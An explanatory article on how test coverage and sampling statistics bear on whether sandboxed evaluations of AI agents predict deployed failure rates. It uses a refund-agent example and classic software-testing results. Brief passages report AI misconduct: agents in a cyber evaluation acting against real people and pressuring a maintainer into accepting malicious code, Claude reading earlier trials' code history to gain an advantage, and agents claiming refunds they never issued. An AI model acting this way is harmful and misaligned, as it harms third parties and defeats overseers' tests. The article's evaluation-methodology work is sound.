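# Coverage criteria for sandboxed evaluations of AI agents

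## What a sandboxed agent evaluation is and what it is taken to show

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. For example, a coding agent opens files and runs programs, and a customer service agent looks up orders and issues refunds. Companies and government institutes test such agents in sandboxes, which are closed, resettable environments where they can act without affecting live systems. A sandbox may contain a copied website, a database of invented customers, simulated payment services and a second language model that plays the customer. The testers run the agent through a set of tasks, count its failures and use the count to judge how it will behave in real use.

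Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write that evaluations can "inform decisions about real-world use". Such a decision relies on a large inference, that results in the sandbox predict how the agent will do in a stated deployment. This is called the representativeness claim. Engineers who test programs, chips and cars face the same difficulty because they can never try every case. One of their tools is the coverage criterion, a rule that lists the items a test suite must exercise, such as the lines of a program or the combinations of weather and road. Coverage is the share of those items that the suite has exercised. For an agent, the list might include every tool or every kind of customer request. How much full coverage adds to the representativeness claim can partly be calculated.

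### One run of a refund agent

For example, an online retailer might want an agent to answer refund requests. A tester writes a task in which a customer ordered a kettle for 64 dollars and it arrived twelve days ago with a crack in it. The shop's policy allows a full refund for damage within thirty days of delivery. The tester also records what counts as a correct outcome. A second language model plays the customer, using a short brief containing the order number, the complaint and an instruction to be curt. It opens the conversation by complaining that the kettle came broken.

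The harness, which is the software that gives the agent's model tools, runs its actions and records them, passes this message to the model. The model can't read the order records directly. It can only write requests to use tools, and it starts with a request to check the customer's identity. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text. In the live shop the request would go to the customer database, but in the sandbox it goes to a mock tool that stands in for the real one. A mock tool is either an ordinary program or another language model that makes up plausible replies. This one finds a match in a small table of invented customers. The model then looks up the order, fetches the refund policy, tells the customer what it proposes, waits for the customer to agree and calls the refund tool with the amount 64. The mock refund tool writes a row in the sandbox's database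 and returns a success message without moving any money.

A grader then decides whether the run succeeded or failed. Graders can be programs, models or people, and several can grade the same run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, includes a refund task much like this one. A program checks that the database shows a processed refund and a closed ticket, and that the tool calls include an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation. The conversation may not exceed ten turns. A language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

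Of these checks, the database check is the hardest for an agent to pass with false claims, because an agent can tell a customer that a refund is coming without calling the refund tool. For this reason, Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, grades the banking tasks in its *𝜏³-Bench* on changes to a simulated database, regardless of how polished the conversation is. A pass or fail score still omits much of what the agent did. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an audit of full transcripts from τ-bench, the original version of Sierra's benchmark, in which wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested, a pattern that final scores alone would not have revealed. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found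 a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen.

The grade applies to the model and the harness together. If the retailer keeps the model but rewrites the harness, for example by removing a tool or changing how the refund policy is presented, it has a different agent, and the existing grades are evidence about the previous one.

### Why testers close the environment

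The most obvious reason for using a sandbox is safety. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its main current concern is agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. Its harness runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in to be executed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation that July in which agents with access to the open internet took sustained action against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and that agents invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. A refund agent is less dangerous, but testing one against the live payment service would still send real money to people who hadn't asked for it.

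Sandboxes also make tests repeatable. Every trial of the kettle task starts from the same database, so a tester who changes the model and sees a different failure rate can look for the cause in the model. This works only if the sandbox is fully reset between trials. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials. Even with a complete reset, the agent may act differently from one trial to the next, so testers run each task several times. An agent that gets a task right 75% of the time will get it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

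A company can also run an agent through thousands of sandbox tasks whenever it changes a line of the instructions, without harming customers. Comparing two versions on live traffic takes days or weeks, and the worse version's mistakes affect real people. Anthropic recommends automated evaluations for all these reasons, but warns that they can create "false confidence" if they do not match real usage patterns.

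Repeatable results are easily mistaken for reliable ones. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) write in *AI Sandboxes* that "reproducibility is not transfer". A sandbox with fixed starting states and software versions can produce the same wrong result on every run about how an agent would perform in the real shop.

### Failing here and failing this often

Suppose that in one run the agent refunds 640 dollars for the 64-dollar kettle. If the grader read the database correctly and the situation could arise in the real shop, that run establishes that the agent can make this mistake. The retailer then has a fault to repair, however unusual the request was. But neither a single run nor a long list of faults can establish that the agent will get three refunds in a hundred wrong, because that rate depends on which requests customers send, in what proportions, and how often the agent gets each kind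 wrong.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the distinction between debug testing and acceptance testing from older software engineering. Debug testing looks for failures and deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao likens debug testing to driving practice, where the instructor repeats whatever the pupil does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. Most benchmarks designed to challenge models are closer to debug testing.

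The number of faults in a program can be a very poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. On simple assumptions, repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

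Besides showing that an agent failed on the tasks it was given, an evaluation can be used to estimate how often it would fail on similar tasks. People easily mistake that estimate for how often the agent will fail in use. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy covers more questions, and estimates of it are more uncertain. But "similar" means similar to the questions in the benchmark. For the refund agent, that universe is every task the tester might have written in the same manner, and real customers' requests may differ from those tasks.

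A claim about use has to be much more specific than a score. Zhao drafts one for a customer-support model that answers billing questions, which would accept this version only if, for customers with a stated pattern of use, the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%. The threshold is invented, and such statistical bounds need their own theory, but the draft specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the decision. Singh and colleagues want sandbox results to be similarly bounded, with the assumptions, the set of scenarios and the uncertainty stated. They hold that these results can support a deployment claim but never prove it, and they use an "assumption gate" and a weakest-link rule to limit how strong the claim may be.

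### From a sandbox rate to a deployed rate

Three more terms are needed to say exactly where a sandbox score and a deployed failure rate can differ. The operational profile describes how often different kinds of input occur in real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed it as a guide to where developers should focus their effort and testing. The operating domain is the written set of conditions under which a system should work, such as "orders from the past year, in English, up to 100 dollars". It sets the limits of use but not the frequencies within them. Fidelity is how closely the sandbox's responses match those of the real environment, in the respects that matter for the claim. A mock refund tool that always responds immediately may be perfectly faithful for a claim about refund amounts but useless for a claim about what the agent does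 when the payment service hangs.

Now divide the requests into kinds and number them *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let qᵢ be the share of tests that belong to kind *i*, and pᵢ the share of real requests. Let sᵢ be the agent's failure rate on that kind in the sandbox, and dᵢ its failure rate on that kind in deployment. Then

sandbox failure rate = Σ qᵢ × sᵢ

deployed failure rate = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

The expression for deployment is standard in software reliability. Zhao gives it for single inputs, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the grouped version to systems built from several language-model agents. The sandbox's sum can differ from it in three ways. The tests can leave out a kind of request that occurs in use (qᵢ = 0). They can include every kind but in the wrong proportions (q ≠ p). Or the sandbox can imitate a kind of request badly, so that the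 agent fails more or less often there than it would in the shop (s ≠ d).

Wrong proportions alone can badly distort an evaluation's result. Suppose the retailer's testers have identified four kinds of request and, to be thorough, test them equally. Suppose also that the sandbox is perfectly faithful, so s and d are the same.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of tests | Points added to sandbox rate | Share of use | Points added to deployed rate |
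|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened item, inside the return window | 1% | 25% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Item arrived damaged | 5% | 25% | 1.25 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Order paid partly with a gift card | 20% | 25% | 5.00 | 1.9% | 0.38 |
| Courier has recorded a delivery, customer denies it | 40% | 25% | 10.00 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Total | | 100% | 16.50 | 100% | 1.72 |

The sandbox rate is 16.5%, which overestimates the deployed rate of 1.72% by nearly ten times, even though the suite covered every kind of request and the sandbox imitated each one exactly. About 60% of the sandbox rate comes from disputed deliveries, which make up one in a thousand real requests.

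The suite's rate can also be too low. Suppose a second retailer uses the same agent but has a web form that handles simple returns, so that only awkward cases reach the agent. The four kinds, in the order of the table, make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the agent's cases. The deployed rate is then 23.1%, while the same suite still gives 16.5%, even though coverage is complete for both retailers. This is the point of Zhao's title and of the remark that coverage alone does not establish a match to actual use.

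Language models show the same effect on real test data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o on two reading-comprehension sets. Zhao reports that it scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. A user whose questions came 90% from the easier set and 10% from the harder one would see about 87% correct answers. If the proportions were reversed, the user would see about 59%.

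Testers can correct wrong weights if they keep a separate failure rate for each kind of request. They multiply those rates by the shares in use instead of the shares in testing, which changes the table's 16.5% to 1.72%. They can then still test disputed deliveries far more often than such requests occur, which is sensible because a thousand tests drawn in proportion to use would contain about one. But this correction requires knowing p, the shares in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set their weights from the sizes of the datasets, and Tunctürk and colleagues simply chose a split of 20% and 80% for their case study. Both teams are open about this. A retailer with a year of support logs could estimate p better, although customers may ask an agent for things they never asked a person.

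Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of requests come from people who received the item as a gift and have no order number, the agent mishandles 60% of these requests, and the four known kinds share the remaining 95% in their old proportions. Testers who had weighted those four perfectly would still report a failure rate of 1.72%, while the rate in deployment would be 4.63%. A coverage criterion addresses this gap, but only if gift recipients are on its list.

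Inaccuracies in a sandbox distort the estimated failure rate most when they affect common tasks. If simple returns fail 4% of the time in the real shop instead of the sandbox's 1%, because real customers paste in half an email and forget the order number, the deployed failure rate rises from 1.72% to 4.42%. If disputed deliveries, which are rare, always fail instead of failing 40% of the time, the rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Testers tend to take the most care over unusual cases, but common cases need more care when the claim is about how often the agent fails.

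All this depends on how finely the testers divide requests into kinds. Tunctürk and colleagues ask for groups within which requests are interchangeable in difficulty, which is a demanding condition for language models. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If "item arrived damaged" includes both neat and rambling messages, but the simulated customer writes only neat ones, the testers will count that kind as covered even though they have missed most of what is in it. In the formula, this appears as s ≠ d. With a finer list, it would appear as a missing kind, which a coverage criterion could catch.

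The gaps can also hide one another. The whole difference between the deployed rate and the sandbox rate is

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × sᵢ, from wrong weights

\+ Σ pᵢ × (dᵢ − sᵢ), from poor imitation

\+ Σ pᵢ × dᵢ over the untested kinds, from what the suite left out

where the sums for weights and imitation run over the tested kinds. Wrong weights took 14.78 points off the first retailer's rate on the way from sandbox to shop. If simple returns really failed 17.4% of the time there, poor imitation would put the same 14.78 points back, and the deployed rate would come out at 16.5%, exactly as the sandbox had it. The retailer would have every reason to be pleased with its test suite, which would be wrong about nine requests in ten.

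## What passed tests can prove: the theory

Testing one request of each kind makes sense if that request can stand for all the others of its kind. Goodenough and Gerhart formalized this idea in 1975. They listed the conditions that matter in a program's specification and code, and put two inputs in the same class only if they matched on every condition. For the refund agent, the conditions might be whether the item arrived damaged, whether the return window is still open and whether the customer paid with a gift card. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight classes, so eight tests would cover them all.

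### When one test per class is enough

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) identified the assumption behind those eight tests. One test can stand for its class only if the class is homogeneous, meaning that every member succeeds or every member fails. In a mixed class, the tester may pick a request that the agent handles well while a customer later sends one that it doesn't. Some finer division would always have separated the two requests, but the tester would have needed it before knowing where the fault was.

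Perfectly homogeneous classes do exist in theory. Two inputs belong to the same class if the specification requires the same output for both and the program produces the same output for both. The program therefore either passes on every input in a class or fails on all of them. If a tester tries one input from each class and all of them pass, the program is correct.

It is hard to find out which classes have members. A tester who has never seen a conversation in the class "the policy requires a full refund and the agent refuses it" can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Showing that all the mismatched classes are empty amounts to proving the program correct, after which the tests add nothing. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that testers can't in general obtain perfect classes, and that with imperfect ones, choosing tests may be as hard as before.

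### Random tests as the rival

Imperfect classes might still be better than none. To find out how much better, Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing, which takes tests from every class, with the same number of tests picked at random from all inputs. If the program fails on a share *r* of inputs, *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and partition testing, with nᵢ tests in a class whose failure rate is rᵢ, does so with probability

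1 − (1 − r₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − r₂)ⁿ² × …

Their simplest model makes all classes equally likely and puts every failure into one class, the arrangement that most favours partition testing. With 50 classes and an overall failure rate of 1%, random testing was still 79% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it was 98% as likely. In this model the ratio can't fall below about 63%, however many classes there are.

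A more realistic model, from earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, has 25 classes of different sizes. Each class has a 2% chance of being one where almost every test fails; otherwise, fewer than 5% of its tests fail. In one set of simulations, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Duran and Ntafos had calculated that 32 random tests would match 25 partition tests, so a tester who can easily generate seven more tests doesn't need to define the classes.

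Partition testing clearly outperformed random testing only when Hamlet and Taylor changed where the failures were. They set up 24 classes that random inputs seldom reached and kept the program's overall failure rate low. Partition testing was clearly better if at least one in a hundred of those classes failed every time, but random testing was better if only one in a thousand did. Making the classes much less homogeneous reduced partition testing's effectiveness by at most 22%, so homogeneity mattered little. The advantage came from running more tests in places where failures were likely, which requires some idea of where those places are.

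Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend narrow classes built around suspected faults. Their examples include routines written by a project's least experienced programmer, routines with a history of failure and routines that make a designer uneasy. They also hold that partitioning is the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they would otherwise first appear in use. A retailer would do better to test directly whether a caller can talk the agent into refunding somebody else's order than to wait for a random sample to show it. But once the developers have repaired the suspected faults, passing those tests gives little reason to trust the rest of the program.

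### Finding faults and delivering reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) draws a contrast similar to Zhao's between debug testing and acceptance testing. It compares debug testing with operational testing, which draws inputs with the frequencies of real use. Under either method, testers fix whatever faults they find, and the better method is the one that leaves the program with the lower failure rate.

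The unit of the analysis is a failure region, meaning a set of failing inputs that one repair removes. Let fᵢ be the chance that a real input falls in region *i*, and hᵢ the chance that a debug test hits it. A region that survives *T* tests goes on contributing fᵢ to the failure rate, so the expected rates after testing are

after debug testing: Σ fᵢ × (1 − hᵢ)ᵀ

after operational testing: Σ fᵢ × (1 − fᵢ)ᵀ

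Debug testing wins if hᵢ is larger than fᵢ for every region, which is what its practitioners hope. Otherwise, which method wins can depend on the number of tests. In one example, a program has a large region that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and 19 small ones that each cause a failure once in 10,000. Debug testers are good at finding the large region but rarely find the small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.07% with operational testing but still 0.19% with debug testing.

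A second example is more worrying for anyone who judges a test suite by the failures it finds. The program fails 1.5% of the time, and the target is a failure rate of 1%. One large region causes two thirds of the failures, and five small ones cause the rest. Each method gets six tests. The debug testers have a 50% chance of hitting each small region, which is far better than random. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, against 9% for operational testing, but they reach the target only 4.1% of the time, against 5.8%. They usually find only some of the small regions, and reaching the target requires fixing either the large one or all five small ones.

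Frankl and colleagues find that either debug testing or operational testing can deliver more reliability, depending on the circumstances. Debug testing delivers more if the testers guess well where the large failure regions are, and it may be the only way to improve a program whose failures are too rare to appear in a realistic sample. Operational testing delivers more when debug testers keep finding faults that users would rarely encounter. Only operational testing also measures the reliability achieved, so debug testing may produce an excellent program without giving its developers any way to show that it is.

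### What *n* passes are worth

For tests drawn from real use, the measurement is simple. A program with failure rate *r* passes one such test with probability 1 − r, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. After *n* passes and no failures, the question is how large *r* could be before such a clean run would have been unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the limit solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

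Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If all *n* tests pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a set of *n* tests would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. A limit of 1% needs about 300 passes, a limit of 1 in 1,000 about 3,000, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. Zhao's draft claim for a billing model, which sets an upper bound of 2.5% on serious failures, would need about 120 conversations without a serious failure. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

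The formula does not depend on the size of the program, the number of classes or the ingenuity of the tests. Hamlet and Taylor make the comparison at 99% confidence, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6. If a suite tests each of 100 classes once and is about as good as a random sample, it supports a limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 25. A limit of one in a million requires 4.6 million passed tests.

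*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how engineers used the method at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. They put the computer system that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. The paper also lists the assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to such claims. The tests must follow the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent, the testers must be able to detect any failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. If a test fails at a nuclear plant, the developers correct the software and restart the count from zero.

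### Why very high reliability is out of reach

The price of a stricter limit rises in proportion, and for some systems it becomes absurd. A requirement often quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that software had met such a figure. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate who has watched the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is then

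t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion. Makers of automated cars face the same problem, measured in miles instead of hours.

The observer could start with a stronger opinion, but the conclusion would then depend more on that opinion than on the tests. Someone who will test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the system can be expected to run for a million without failure, must believe roughly that before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that might justify such a belief. A developer's good record provides limited support. If a method has produced five successes in five projects, an observer who began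 without an opinion should give the sixth a 6/7 probability of success. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but still well short of a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such levels of dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

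In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their earlier message was still valid. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for. By then, computers were cheap enough for very long simulated campaigns, so the doubt shifted to whether the test harness and the grader could be trusted completely.

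### When customers differ from the tests

A clean run supports its limit only for the mix of inputs in the tests. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Bishop and Povyakalo supply a partial one, for cases where the testers have divided the inputs into classes and know how many tests each class received. With pᵢ as the share of class *i* in use and nᵢ as its number of passed tests, a cautious 95% limit is

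3 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

The reasoning is deliberately pessimistic. All the failures that the clean run does not rule out might be in the class where they do the most damage, the one with the most use per test.

This example uses the four kinds of refund request from the previous section and assumes that a better agent has passed all of 3,000 faithful tests. Simple returns made up 90% of the first retailer's requests and 10% of the second's; damaged items made up 8% and 20%; gift-card orders, 1.9% and 30%; and disputed deliveries, 0.1% and 40%. The table gives the 95% upper limits from an exact calculation.

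| Division of the 3,000 passed tests | Limit for the first retailer | Limit for the second retailer | Limit for any mix of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the first retailer's requests (2,700, 240, 57 and 3) | 0.1% | 25% | 63% |
| Equally (750 each) | 0.36% | 0.16% | 0.4% |

The 25% comes from three tests. Three passes leave room for a failure rate of up to 63% on disputed deliveries, and these are 40% of the second retailer's cases. The other 2,997 passes do nothing to lower that figure. (The shortcut formula is more cautious still, and gives 40%.)

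The second row shows one way coverage can support a claim about reliability. With 750 passes in every class, the limit stays at or below 0.4% however customers divide among the four kinds, although the first retailer gets a weaker limit than a proportional sample would have given. Each class needs many passes, because after a single pass the 95% upper limit on that class's failure rate is 95%.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has five classes and 3,000 tests, six of them in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the limit rises from 0.1% to 4%. Running 300 extra tests in that class beforehand would have kept the limit to 0.22%, and running 300 extra in every class would have kept it at 0.1%.

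The same reasoning applies to parts of a program if we count how many times each part runs instead of the number of tests. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop considers a small program that forks into two branches of equal length. If testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and real use splits evenly, the worst-case failure rate rises by a factor of 17, even though the tests executed every line. The worst-case rate doesn't rise under any pattern of use if testing splits evenly between the branches. Bishop assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and doubts that testers could balance runs this way in real programs, which have loops and shared routines.

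A class with no tests is worse than any of these. The agent could fail on every request in it without changing the test results, so the class's whole share of use counts toward the limit. If 5% of requests come from gift recipients and no test includes one, the limit can't be lower than 5%, whatever the results in the other classes.

### Estimating the share nobody has seen

Testers can't look up the share of requests that belong to kinds they have never thought of. They can estimate it, by a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed and that ecologists use to judge how many of an island's animals belong to species missing from their samples. Count the kinds that appear exactly once in a sample and divide by the size of the sample:

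unseen share ≈ kinds seen exactly once / n

This works because each item in the sample can be treated as if it were drawn after all the others. Its kind would then be new only if no other item in the sample shared it. The share of items whose kind occurs once therefore estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. If a retailer sorts 2,000 real conversations into kinds and 24 kinds occur once each, about 1.2% of future conversations should belong to kinds that aren't in the sample. The estimate doesn't show what those kinds are or how many there are.

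Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Each input counts as an animal, and its species might be the path it takes through the code or the error it triggers. Before this, someone who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a vulnerability had no principled way to say how much assurance that provided. Since a first error would be a new species, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimated chance of a new species as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. This bound is still an estimate, and it can be unreliable when the sample is small. A small sample with no singletons, for example, gives an unseen share of zero, which isn't credible.

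Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical open-source programs, with fuzzing runs totaling 8.2 months. The estimators had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the runs grew longer, even though the theory assumes independent draws and the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier ones.

The estimated chance of a surprise applies only to the source of the test inputs. Böhme's figures describe what the fuzzer would produce next, and an attacker or an ordinary user may produce something else. If a language model writes the refund tasks and has stopped producing new kinds, the estimate will be close to zero, even though customers may still make kinds of requests that the model never wrote. An estimate for deployment needs a sample of real conversations.

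### The case for dividing the inputs anyway

A sample from real use will seldom contain the rare kinds, and some researchers thought that Hamlet and Taylor's results had made partitioning look worse than it is. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) collects proofs about how to divide tests among classes. If testers give each class tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. No other allocation guarantees this, because the failures might all be in a class that received less than its proportional share.

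For example, if half of all inputs never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is 10%. Two random tests then find a failure with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. One test from each half finds a failure with probability 20%, because random testing sometimes draws both tests from the half that never fails. Proportional sampling also preserves the 3/n limit, so a retailer can fix the number of tests per class in advance and still make the same claim about reliability.

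The gain is usually small. In experiments on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of the method improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and by 27% at best. Ntafos objected that proportional sampling makes a strong method behave like a weak one, and that exact proportions may require an enormous number of tests. Chen and colleagues reply that partitioning guarantees at least one test in every class, however small, and that approximate proportions are enough. Their procedure gives each class one test, then assigns each further test to the class with the fewest tests so far relative to its size.

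They also describe a stronger 1999 result by Gutjahr. Hamlet and Taylor's models use fixed failure rates, but a real tester doesn't know these rates. Gutjahr treated them as random, independent of one another and equal on average, and found that with *k* classes, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure. For example, suppose one of ten classes contains 99.9% of inputs, and each class has a 1% chance of failing on every input. Ten random tests will almost certainly all fall in the large class, so they find a failure about 1% of the time, while one test in each class finds a failure 9.6% of the time.

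This is a good argument for covering rare kinds of request, and it doesn't contradict Hamlet and Taylor about confidence. The nine small classes in the example together hold 0.1% of inputs, so finding a fault there may hardly change how often users see a failure. Chen and colleagues say that their subject is finding faults. They also doubt that testers should rely on the profile of use, since nobody knows it for a new product, it can change, and it differs between customers.

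### Where agents break the assumptions

The tests in an agent evaluation are rarely independent. Repeated runs of one task, for example, are mostly evidence about that task. If a team writes 300 tasks and runs each ten times, and the agent passes all 3,000 runs, the 3/n formula would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate if the runs were independent. If the agent nearly always handles a given task in the same way, the 3,000 passes provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the limit is nearer 1%. The passes may provide even less evidence if the tasks come from one template, or from one language model that also plays all the customers.

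Teams also often revise an agent's instructions until the suite passes. Hamlet and Taylor considered a release test made of old debugging tests particularly untrustworthy, and under the nuclear rule the count would return to zero after each revision. Frankl and colleagues assume that a repair never causes new failures, which is optimistic for a change of wording that affects every conversation. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this danger in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Their rule accepts a change only if the measured gain on failed tasks outweighs the possible losses on tasks that used to succeed, allowing for error in both measurements.

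That guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of user tasks. Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance when the distribution drifts, but this requires knowing how large the drift is. Customers who find that an agent grants refunds easily may send it different requests next month, and people trying to cheat it will look for the kind of request with the fewest tests. For them, the relevant limit in the table is the one for any mix of requests, which still covers only the four kinds on the list.

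The assumption of a perfect grader fails in two ways. If a grader misses 30% of failures of every kind, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n, and more tests can make up the difference. If it can't detect one kind of failure at all, no number of passed tests can limit how often that failure occurs. For example, a grader that checks only the shop's database will pass an agent that correctly refunds 64 dollars for the kettle but also promises the customer a voucher that doesn't exist.

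## Experiments on code coverage and fault detection

How well a coverage criterion works depends on where programmers make mistakes, which theory can't determine. Researchers have therefore used real programs to measure how much of the code each test suite runs and how many faults it catches. Most of this work is on ordinary code, which includes an agent's harness. Attempts to measure coverage inside the model have been much less successful.

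### Four tests for a five-line function

A programmer could write the shop's rule for damaged items as a short function:

```
def refund(price, damaged, days):
    amount = 0
    if damaged and days <= 30:
        amount = price
    return amount
```

The refund starts at zero and becomes the full price only if both conditions after the `if` hold.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. The test case with the cracked kettle on day twelve runs every line, so it gives 100% on its own. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests produce. The cracked kettle case produces only a "yes" at the `if`, so the tester needs a second case, such as an undamaged kettle, to produce a "no".

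Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The first two tests show this for the damage, and a test with a damaged kettle on day 45 shows it for the date. A stricter criterion, multiple condition coverage, requires the tests to cover every combination of true and false values for the conditions.

| Test | Damaged | Days since delivery | Correct refund | Criterion that first needs it |
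|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 12 | 64 | Statement coverage |
| 2 | No | 12 | 0 | Branch coverage |
| 3 | Yes | 45 | 0 | MC/DC |
| 4 | No | 45 | 0 | Modified condition coverage |

The more conditions a decision has, the larger the gap between the number of tests needed to cover every combination and the number needed for MC/DC. With ten conditions, covering every combination takes 1,024 tests, while about eleven can be enough for MC/DC.

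Under the avionics standard DO-178B, developers must test an aircraft's most critical software to full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. According to Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, many companies also set their own coverage requirements, but hardly anyone outside aviation and research measures more than statement and branch coverage.

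### Planting small faults

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. Mutation testing directly checks whether a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

Suppose the tool changes `and` to `or` in the refund function. The shop then refunds an undamaged kettle on day twelve, which test 2 catches but test 1 doesn't. If the tool deletes the date condition, only test 3 catches the change. If it replaces `<=` with `<`, the function wrongly refuses a customer who asks on exactly day thirty, and all four tests still pass. A suite can therefore satisfy every criterion in the table and still miss an ordinary programming mistake.

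Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If `days` is always a whole number, `days < 31` means the same as `days <= 30`, so no test can tell them apart. Researchers try to leave such equivalent mutants out of the count, although no program can identify all of them. A test suite's mutation score is the share of the remaining mutants that it catches.

Neither method identifies missing code. If the shop's policy forbids a second refund on the same order, this function is missing a check for one, but its coverage is still 100%.

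### Two answers in 2014

Suites with higher coverage usually catch more faults, but they also tend to contain more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of suite size. They randomly sampled the developers' tests for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had that many. They then measured the coverage and mutation score of all 31,000 suites.

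The correlation between coverage and mutation score was measured with Kendall's τ, which compares suites in pairs. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage has the higher mutation score in every pair, and 0 if this is true in half of them. A τ of 0.3 means it is true in about 65% of pairs.

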